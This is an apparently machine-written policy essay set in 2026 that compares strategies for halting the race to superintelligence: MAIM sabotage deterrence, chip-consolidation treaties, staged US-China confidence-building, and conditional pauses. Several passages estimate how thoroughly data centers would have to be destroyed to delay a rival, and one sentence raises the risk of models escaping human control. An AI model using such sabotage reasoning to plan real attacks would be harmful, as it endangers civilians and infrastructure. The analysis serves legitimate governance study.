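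Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. Everyone knows what would trigger retaliation, can see an attack coming and can tell who launched it. The victim's weapons would survive, and its retaliation would almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and all sides understand the situation. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks a clear trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they are unsure about the other three.

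Hendrycks and Khoja argue that some of these comparisons are irrelevant. A country can sabotage a project without having been attacked first, so it doesn't need weapons that would survive an attack. Sabotage can also deter when nobody knows who did it, since a government may hesitate to spend billions on a project that somebody will wreck. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor warning, because the rival may not know whose line it crossed and may mistake the damage for an accident.

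Another difference is the size of the penalty. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that a country loses about as much by stopping its AI program as by having a rival destroy it. If so, it may as well try. Suppose success would be worth 20 times the cost of the project, and failure would lose only the money spent on it. A government that considered nothing else would go ahead if its chance of success was above 1 in 20, so sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to deter it.

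David Abecassis similarly argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threat of delay alone probably wouldn't deter a rival that hopes to dominate the world. The threat would have to include wider punishment, which is more dangerous. He accepts that cautious leaders might still hold back from a project that was very likely to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a country that refused to stop, because the country would have to divert money from research to protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

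### Seeing a rival's progress

MAIM needs good intelligence, because governments could otherwise attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. For example, Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it was racing to ASI.

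Even fairly accurate intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making one. Its opponent's intelligence service would detect 90% of real bids but would also raise an alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is genuine would then be:

(5% × 90%) ÷ (5% × 90% + 95% × 10%) ≈ 32%

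About two out of three alarms would be false. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a government should seek more evidence before it acts on an alarm.

More evidence may be hard to get. Better algorithms, unlike chips and data centers, can't be seen from outside. Arnold cites as an example the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose low cost surprised senior American officials in January 2025. He also expects governments to hide their progress or publish false information about it. Even successful spying may cause trouble, since the secrets that reveal how close a rival is to ASI could also help the spy's own country build it first.

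Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is more optimistic about visibility, at least for China, because he expects poor security at American companies to let Chinese intelligence follow their work. But he adds that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to ASI, so they could misjudge what they see. METR's study of Anthropic supports his caution, since it produced only a wide range of estimates even with the company's cooperation.

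Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat depends on detecting violations, which may require the inspections. A government could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

### Agreeing on what triggers an attack

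The clearest trigger for sabotage that Hendrycks has offered is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Companies are moving toward this gradually. OpenAI's agents already complete some research tasks without help, and there is no obvious success rate at which assistance becomes automation. A country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

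Abecassis also thinks this trigger comes too late. A company could switch from lawful software development to automated AI research using the same models and chips, and some researchers expect ASI to follow within days or weeks. Setting an earlier trigger based on a model's abilities would be difficult too, because developers can't reliably predict those abilities.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from automated research to ASI at months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require an exact trigger. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no country has tested that threat. Delaney similarly notes that Russia doesn't know which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

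These examples show that a vague threat can work, but most people would recognize a power grid failure or a foreign jet over their territory as hostile. AI research is a normal business, so governments would first have to agree that some forms of it resemble an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as the danger becomes clearer, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

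Whether threatened sabotage would work also depends on the speed of AI progress. Mazarr expects ASI to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields. If he is right, no single moment would justify an attack, but there would also be less reason for one. A sudden jump would be more frightening and might leave no time to respond. Delaney thinks MAIM fits a pace between these two, with ASI emerging over months to years.

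### Stopping a dispersed or hardened project

Supporters of MAIM base their case on the size of modern AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and produce so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Chip supply chains are also fragile enough that a powerful country could block them for months or years.

Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in 2026 support part of this argument, because a country with a much weaker military than the United States disabled American-owned data centers. Iran said it was targeting Amazon's hub in Bahrain because the company's platform supported the American military's use of AI, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*. Data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were still out of service in mid-September, months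 after the attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

Iran was already at war when it attacked a few cloud sites in small countries near its coast. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) described the attacks as part of an effort to answer military force with economic harm. That aim is different from stopping an AI project. To stop an American one, China might have to hit hundreds of targets in the United States, and Mazarr thinks neither country could do this to the other without nuclear weapons.

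A rough calculation shows how thorough the damage would have to be. If the United States has 72% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, it has about 14.4 million. An attack that destroyed 90% of them would leave 1.44 million. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, they could repeat the largest training run of 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1,440,000 × 990 trillion) ≈ 351,000 seconds, or about 4 days

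China, with about 2 million chips, would have 200,000 left and would need about 29 days. In practice both would need longer, because the surviving chips would be in different places and might be in use for other work. Training an ASI might also take far more FLOP than the largest run of 2025. Still, destroying most of a large country's chips would probably delay its project rather than end it.

Abecassis reaches the same conclusion about cyberattacks. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to one from before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis also took part in exercises in which people played the American and Chinese governments, and the two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both projects, but he had not seen it stop either one. A few games are weak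 evidence, but they suggest that if a MAIM regime failed, the race could continue at a slower pace while both countries attacked each other.

Attacks also give countries a reason to protect their remaining data centers. The United Arab Emirates is considering building data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. MAIM works best if no country does so. Hendrycks and Khoja expect underground sites to be slow and expensive to build, and think a rival could treat one as evidence of hostile intentions. But a country whose data centers were just hit by foreign drones has an innocent reason to build the next one underground.

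### Keeping escalation in check

An attack on a data center could lead to a wider war even if neither government wanted one. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might therefore be afraid to sabotage an American project, and the United States might continue because it thought China was bluffing. A government could also publicly threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, called this "effective hardening" and thought it plausible, though destabilizing.

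Governments might also attack early because they fear being attacked. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side thinks the other is about to strike and expects to lose if it waits. Stated thresholds and a gradual response would reduce this risk, but both take time, which a government may not have if it believes ASI is weeks away.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to ASI. They argue that governments would have reasons to attack each other's projects even if nobody had written about MAIM, and might do so with less warning and no agreed limits. They admit that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' models.

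This is a fair defense of talking about thresholds and putting data centers in remote places, but a less convincing one of keeping them easy to attack, because that makes an attack more tempting as well as less likely to spread.

### How likely sabotage is to slow AI

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true. For simplicity, he assumes the United States leads and China reacts.

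| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds ASI | 70% |
| China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%. Delaney also points out that the claims affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

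A 25% chance is high enough for governments to plan for, but anyone who thinks ASI would probably kill everyone should consider it far too low to replace a treaty. Delaney treats the choice of policy separately from this forecast. Someone who fears nuclear war more than ASI should want to discourage sabotage, but those who think researchers can't make ASI safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one.

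Neither the American nor the Chinese government shows much sign of thinking in these terms yet. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as building the best model. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) cites MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI. Abecassis asks why, if MAIM's logic is right, states haven't already gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. One possible answer is that no government yet believes ASI is close.

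### Making AI harder to attack

Several of MAIM's critics would protect AI projects from attack instead of relying on threats to sabotage them. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because neither would fully trust the promise, he would also have the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller, also of RAND, propose a similar strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They would make the AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an opponent's AI weapons, without trying to slow AI down.

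Another approach is to make rivals less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States could lower the risk of an attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries. They point out that a rival's fear matters even if world domination through AI turns out to be impossible. Delaney considers a version in which developers build a model that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to create a model without this safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself.

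Dispersal would be a serious problem for a chip treaty. Companies that spread their chips among many hidden, protected sites would be safer from attack, but inspectors would have much more trouble counting the chips. If companies followed the critics' advice for several years, a treaty's initial inventory would be harder to complete. Pause advocates and supporters of MAIM therefore both have an interest in keeping AI chips in large, visible sites.

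### What consolidation would change

Abecassis proposed drawing the line earlier, at chip factories or at the concentration of chips in data centers. Seven months later he co-wrote the November draft, which draws the line at both and keeps a threat of force in its Protective Actions.

| Test | MAIM | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a rival's project | Mostly espionage at first, perhaps inspections later | Chip register and inspectors, with espionage to find hidden sites |
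| Knowing when to act | Vague signs, such as automated AI research | Undeclared chips or unauthorized training |
| Stopping the project | Sabotage of many sites, some perhaps hardened | Shutdown order first, then action against known sites |
| Limiting escalation | Gradual steps, remote sites and talks | Complaints, inspections and limits on force, though the United States and China could block findings |
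| Agreement needed to begin | None | At least the United States and China |

Consolidation makes violations much easier to detect than MAIM does, and makes it much clearer when to respond, because inspectors can count chips but can't measure how close a company is to ASI. This advantage shrinks when existing models do the AI research, since inspectors may not be able to tell this from ordinary use. Neither approach has a safe way to stop a great power that refuses to back down. MAIM has the advantage that a government can start it without anyone else's consent.

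Gathering chips in fewer places would make a threat against them more credible. If each attack had a 90% chance of disabling its site, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all of a country's sites would be 35% if it had ten, but only 0.5% if it had 50. Scher and colleagues count the ease of disabling chips as an advantage of consolidation. The commenter who defended MAIM similarly suggested that countries might agree to centralize their chips so that they all remained vulnerable.

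A government planning to build ASI could also take advantage of this by destroying its rival's data centers first and then training alone. But the rival would still have its missiles and could destroy the aggressor's data centers in return. In this respect, concentrated chips are less dangerous than concentrated nuclear weapons, whose owner may feel pressure to use them before losing them. This protection disappears if only one country can reach the other's data centers, or if the attacked country's armed forces depend on the AI in its data centers to fight back.

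Consolidation would also put more civilian services at risk. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that countries could use more specialized AI infrastructure, which might let an attacker disable training without cutting off ordinary users. But under the November draft, lawful training runs would be small, so most chips at a large site would probably be serving customers. An attack could interrupt work in hospitals and banks, so a government might hesitate to carry it out. A remote switch that stopped only the forbidden job would be a better threat, but it would need secure chips that don't yet exist.

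The two approaches may also depend on each other. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM's tools "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements", because governments won't accept inspections without a strong reason. Fear of sabotage could be that reason, but it could also make governments less willing to accept inspections, since a government that expects an attack may not want to give its rival a list of sites. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as an example of the prevention they have in mind, but inspectors lost track of much of Iran's enriched uranium after those strikes.

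### Combining an international body with national threats

The 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would permanently combine the two approaches. The organization would run the most advanced models, but every member state would have its own means to monitor and halt dangerous AI projects, including the organization's. The proposal calls this multi-sovereign deterrence.

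If withholding chips and using the collective off-switches failed to stop a dangerous project, a single state could intervene in extreme cases. The limits on AI capabilities would change over time. Under the proposal, European countries could start a coalition open to everyone and announce in advance which AI projects might cause them to intervene. They would leave the thresholds vague and hope that public pressure would persuade reluctant governments to join.

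Under MAIM, two countries with equally good models could still race to automate their factories and armies, because the one that used its models more aggressively would gain an advantage. Factories built for civilian goods might also switch quickly to making weapons. An agency that only counted chips could not limit these uses, but an organization that ran the models could.

The two parts support each other in some ways. The organization would give its members much better information than spies could, so they would have fewer false alarms. The members' power to intervene would also restrain an organization that might otherwise become more powerful than any government. A country that attacked one of the facilities would lose some of its own access to AI, since all members would depend on them.

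That shared dependence also weakens the threat of sabotage. The more useful the organization became, the less willing its members would be to disable it, even if its leaders had begun to abuse their power. Members might use an off-switch, but a country that controlled the facility could try to disable the switch first. If it succeeded, the other members could shut the facility down only by attacking a site full of other countries' staff.

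Giving more countries the power to intervene would also increase the risk of mistakes. Suppose each country has a 2% chance in any year of acting on a false alarm, independently of the others. With two countries, the chance of at least one mistaken intervention is about 4% a year. With ten, it is 18% a year, and over ten years it rises to 87%:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Better information would reduce these figures, and using an off-switch by mistake would do far less damage than firing a missile by mistake. The proposal would therefore be safer if each country could take only reversible measures on its own, such as suspending a training run, and if destructive measures required several countries to agree. A group of members could still protect everyone against the organization, but no single government could destroy the shared chips out of fear.

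The campaign to bring countries in would rely on threats before any of these safeguards existed. European governments would warn the United States and China that they might act against those countries' AI projects, even though Europe has fewer intelligence resources and fewer chips than either. The United States might respond by offering them a place in a treaty, or by hardening its data centers and withholding chips from Europe.

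## Ordering the steps from today's race to a treaty in force

Even governments that wanted a chip treaty would have to agree on the order of the steps, because whoever moves first gives something up before knowing whether the other side will follow. American and Soviet negotiators never solved this problem for atomic energy. To avoid this problem, the November draft starts with steps that require governments to give up little, then has them take the more demanding steps simultaneously.

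### Who would disarm first in 1946

The two governments proposed nearly opposite sequences:

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Atomic Development Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them | A convention bans making and using atomic weapons |
| Next | The Authority takes over the dangerous plants, and punishments for violators come into force | Countries destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six |
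| Last | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over its remaining knowledge | A committee works out how to check that countries have complied |

Baruch gave no dates for the American steps. Acheson's committee pointed out that if the plan broke down along the way, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." In July 1946, President Truman told Baruch more bluntly that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

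The best criticism of this order came from Truman's secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace. He wrote to the president that month that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its atomic research. Under the plan, Moscow would have to give up both at once, and Washington would then decide whether to continue. Wallace wanted the United States to commit itself to destroying its bombs by a certain date, or after other countries had taken certain actions.

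The Soviet Union's proposed order of steps would have put the risk on the United States instead. In 1948 the Soviet government offered to have the ban and the controls take effect on the same day. Most other governments replied that a ban could start at once while a control system would take years to build, so the ban would still come first in practice. The UN Atomic Energy Commission had recommended in 1946 that the treaty contain a step-by-step schedule, but its talks stalled before it wrote one.

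### From a hotline to a halt

In Appendix B of the November draft, Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take without a treaty. They could find out where the world's AI chips are, fund research on secure chips, test inspection methods with satellite data, set up hotlines and avoid building covert data centers. Most of these steps are useful even to a government that never signs a treaty. For example, a government that knows where the chips are can enforce export controls better.

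Appendix C then describes six stages. Scher and colleagues call them a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and give no dates.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They rule out some uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries start tracking chips and publish a little of what they find.
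2. Officials set up secure lines of communication. Each year the two countries confidentially tell each other what their most important AI systems can do, what hardware runs them, and where their data centers are and how large. They give notice of major training runs, but keep their models and algorithms secret.
3. They negotiate the treaty's main limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
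4. The treaty takes effect, with the training ban, the consolidation of chips and the restrictions on research.
5. Governments use the time to work on making ASI safe and on problems such as unemployment and misuse.
6. The world builds ASI, with safety measures in place.

The appendix does not work out what each country would gain and lose along the way. Its measures imply roughly this bargain:

| Stage | United States gives up | United States receives | China gives up | China receives |
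|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First use of AI cyberattacks on vital services | The same promise from China and some data on its chips | First use of AI cyberattacks on vital services | The same promise from the United States and some data on its chips |
| 2 | Some secrecy about its best systems | A list of Chinese data centers and warning of large runs | Secrecy about the size and location of its data centers | Warning of large American runs |
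| 3 | Some company secrets at test sites | Evidence of whether inspections work in China | Some company secrets at test sites | Evidence of whether inspections work in the United States |
| 4 | The chance to turn its lead in chips into better models | Assurance that China is not building ASI | The chance to catch up by training larger models | A halt to American progress and probably easier access to AI chips |

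China would give up more information than the United States at the second stage. Private researchers have already located many American data centers from public records, while American officials don't know how many smuggled chips China has or where they all are. China would be in a position much like the one Wallace described, revealing what the United States most wants to know in the hope of a treaty the United States might never sign.

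At the fourth stage the United States would give up more. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Both countries would come under the same training limits on the same day, so neither would have to stop first. But the United States would keep about seven times as many chips as China, and could resume training within hours if the treaty collapsed. Truman might have approved of keeping that advantage. A Chinese negotiator would see the same danger that Moscow saw in 1946, although China would have its own chips, while the Soviet Union had no bombs.

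Wallace's remedy would help here too. The two countries could agree at the start that each disclosure by one would trigger a specified step by the other. For example, when China handed over its list of data centers, the United States might have to relax a particular export control.

### What a slow start would cost

Scher and colleagues defend stages on the grounds that arms control has usually developed this way and that governments can begin before they are ready for a halt. The drawback is that nothing limits training until the fourth stage.

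Suppose the first three stages took three years and training efficiency tripled each year. A run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would then produce a model that takes 27 times as much computing to train today, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to drop from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter also kept doubling every nine months, it would be 16 times as large after three years, and inspectors would start with far more chips to find.

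Talks about a halt might also speed up the race. The 2025 drafts let existing models stay in use, so a company that expected a ban would want to finish its next model first. A temporary ceiling at the second stage, such as a promise not to exceed the largest run so far, would reduce this incentive, but Appendix C doesn't include one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union set a precedent for a temporary limit when they stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

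### A pause that depends on test results

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose, would postpone the hardest concession, but most of its duties would apply from the start, without waiting for AI to become dangerous. Developers of models above a set amount of computing would have to accept audits of the models, their security and their management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing they used.

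Only the pause is conditional. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each large model during development. If they found the risk unacceptable, the country developing it would have to stop work on it. The rules would cover military models and make no exception for an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would need both the United States and China.

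The United States could sign this much more easily than the November draft, because the country would lose its lead only if the tests went badly. It also fits how governments usually behave. Scholefield and colleagues think people may react only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents in the meantime.

But the treaty moves the dispute to the point when a government must stop its most capable model. The dispute would be hardest to settle then, because the model would look most valuable and the government could easily contest the evidence for stopping it. Scholefield and colleagues review work on testing by Righetti, who suggests first working out what would convince politicians, then designing tests to provide it. One example is a controlled trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with an AI's help. Such a trial would be persuasive about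 weapons but would show little about whether a model might escape human control.

A finding against a model would also stop only that model, so a rival could continue with one that had not yet failed. Each country would also have to trust the other's testers. The relevant US body has agreements to test models from five leading companies, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). But the system that President Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary and expressly excludes mandatory licensing.

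Scher and colleagues' objection to pausing later also applies here, since a test can find a dangerous model only after someone has built it. This is a strong argument against relying on the conditional pause alone. The treaty's other duties would still be useful early steps, and they are more concrete than most of what comes before the fourth stage in Appendix C.

### Starting with national laws

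*A Narrow Path* would start with national regulators, who could stop training runs and revoke licenses. One researcher red-teamed the plan, meaning that they looked for ways it could fail, by asking how it would work in China. They found four weaknesses:

- The plan relies on regulators who are independent of politics. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and face pressure from ministries and favored companies, so small concessions might grow until a regulator was ignoring a forbidden project.
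- Local officials might protect an AI company that brought growth and prestige. During a campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors.
- A company could train several models below the licensing limit and then merge them into a more powerful one.
- China's interests might change. It currently depends on foreign chips, but once it could make enough of its own, it would lose less by breaking the treaty.

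The researcher thought that a treaty should ask China for competence and openness to checks rather than for independent regulators. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way, with IAEA inspectors alongside Chinese agencies. A treaty could also offer training and equipment to local officials, which would be a tactful way to monitor them. The researcher warned against concluding that China could not be a partner, and thought the United States and its AI companies might currently be the bigger obstacle.

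The fourth weakness makes timing difficult. The United States has little reason to stop while it is ahead, and China will have less reason to stop once it no longer needs American chips. A treaty is most likely if both governments come to fear ASI before China's chip industry catches up. Only the second phase of *A Narrow Path*, which begins after the national rules are in place, deals with countries that break away. The researcher wanted the plan to give countries reasons to stay, such as access to advanced chips and a share of the profits from safe AI, and to offer these from the beginning.

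### Starting without every country

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt could work before every country had joined. The coalition would need the United States and China, along with countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control essential parts of the chip supply chain. It would work against outsiders in several ways:

- Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and their existing chips would gradually wear out.
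- Inspectors at members' data centers would stop outsiders from renting chips for forbidden work.
- Members would forbid their own citizens and companies to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere in the world.
- Countries that joined would get computing time for permitted uses, and poorer ones would get technical help. Those that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and, as a last resort, the use of force.

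MIRI's team concedes that countries outside the treaty would still pose problems. Monitoring them would cost money, which might discourage small countries from joining early. Members could hide forbidden projects in outside countries. A few researchers who moved to one could greatly help its program, and companies free of the rules could undercut those that obeyed them. If members thought an outsider was close to ASI and doubted that they could stop it, they might abandon the treaty and race too.

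A coalition of only the United States and China would leave out a large number of chips. On Epoch AI's estimates, about 18% of the world's AI computing power is in other countries. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, that is 3.6 million. A country with just 1% of those would have 36,000, and at the efficiency MIRI assumes it could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (36,000 × 990 trillion) ≈ 14 million seconds, or 162 days

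MIRI's team therefore considers it vital that every country with very large numbers of chips join.

Waiting for the remaining chips to wear out would help only if research also slowed. If an outsider lost a quarter of its chips each year while its training efficiency tripled, its effective computing power would still grow 2.25-fold a year (0.75 × 3). The coalition's advantage would grow only if the outsider's efficiency improved by less than a third annually. Such slow progress is plausible because most AI researchers and most of the chips they need for experiments would be in member countries. MIRI's team expects that a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

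Exclusion might also backfire by giving outsiders a reason to build their own chip industries. American export controls have encouraged China to do this, though its industry has grown slowly so far. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy with a license, because they were trying to develop their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output supports his view.

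MIRI's claim is therefore convincing for a coalition missing a few smaller countries, but not for one missing China, which would be the outsider most able to build a chip industry and the hardest to punish.

### How far governments had come by December 2026

The United States and China have taken a few of the early steps, though not as part of a plan to halt AI. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments had confirmed the channel. The dialogue is officially called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general,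 so the name does not mean the dialogue is about ASI. Berkowitz also noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two governments would tell each other.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 understanding that humans, not AI, would control the use of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues treat the 2024 understanding as a foundation for their first stage.

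The military understanding falls under the first stage of Appendix C, and the channel falls under the second. Neither country has promised to declare its chips, list its data centers or give notice of training runs. Of the early steps, these would most help a later treaty.

The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position sounds closer to a treaty, but he risks little by taking it while Trump refuses, and calling for human control does not commit him to accepting American inspectors. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including on foreign data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power.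 Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The United Nations offers a wider forum but has little authority. All 193 members took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In consultations beforehand, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A new UN scientific panel of 40 experts presented its first report, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared that doing so would politicize the evidence.

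Meanwhile, the United States and China are gathering separate groups of partners. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The American counterpart, Pax Silica, aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals. It has 24 signatories, including the Netherlands, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles. Pax Silica is planning a system to verify the origin of chip shipments, starting with a trial in Panama. A chip treaty could use such a system to track exports, but China is not a member of Pax Silica, and the initiative is meant to speed up trade in AI rather than limit it.

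News coverage up to early December shows no national legislature or governing party endorsing a chip treaty. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar comes close to the November draft in one respect, since its definition of superintelligence includes a system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

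In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, as PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reported in December. Less than three months earlier, his government had rejected a ban on superintelligence.
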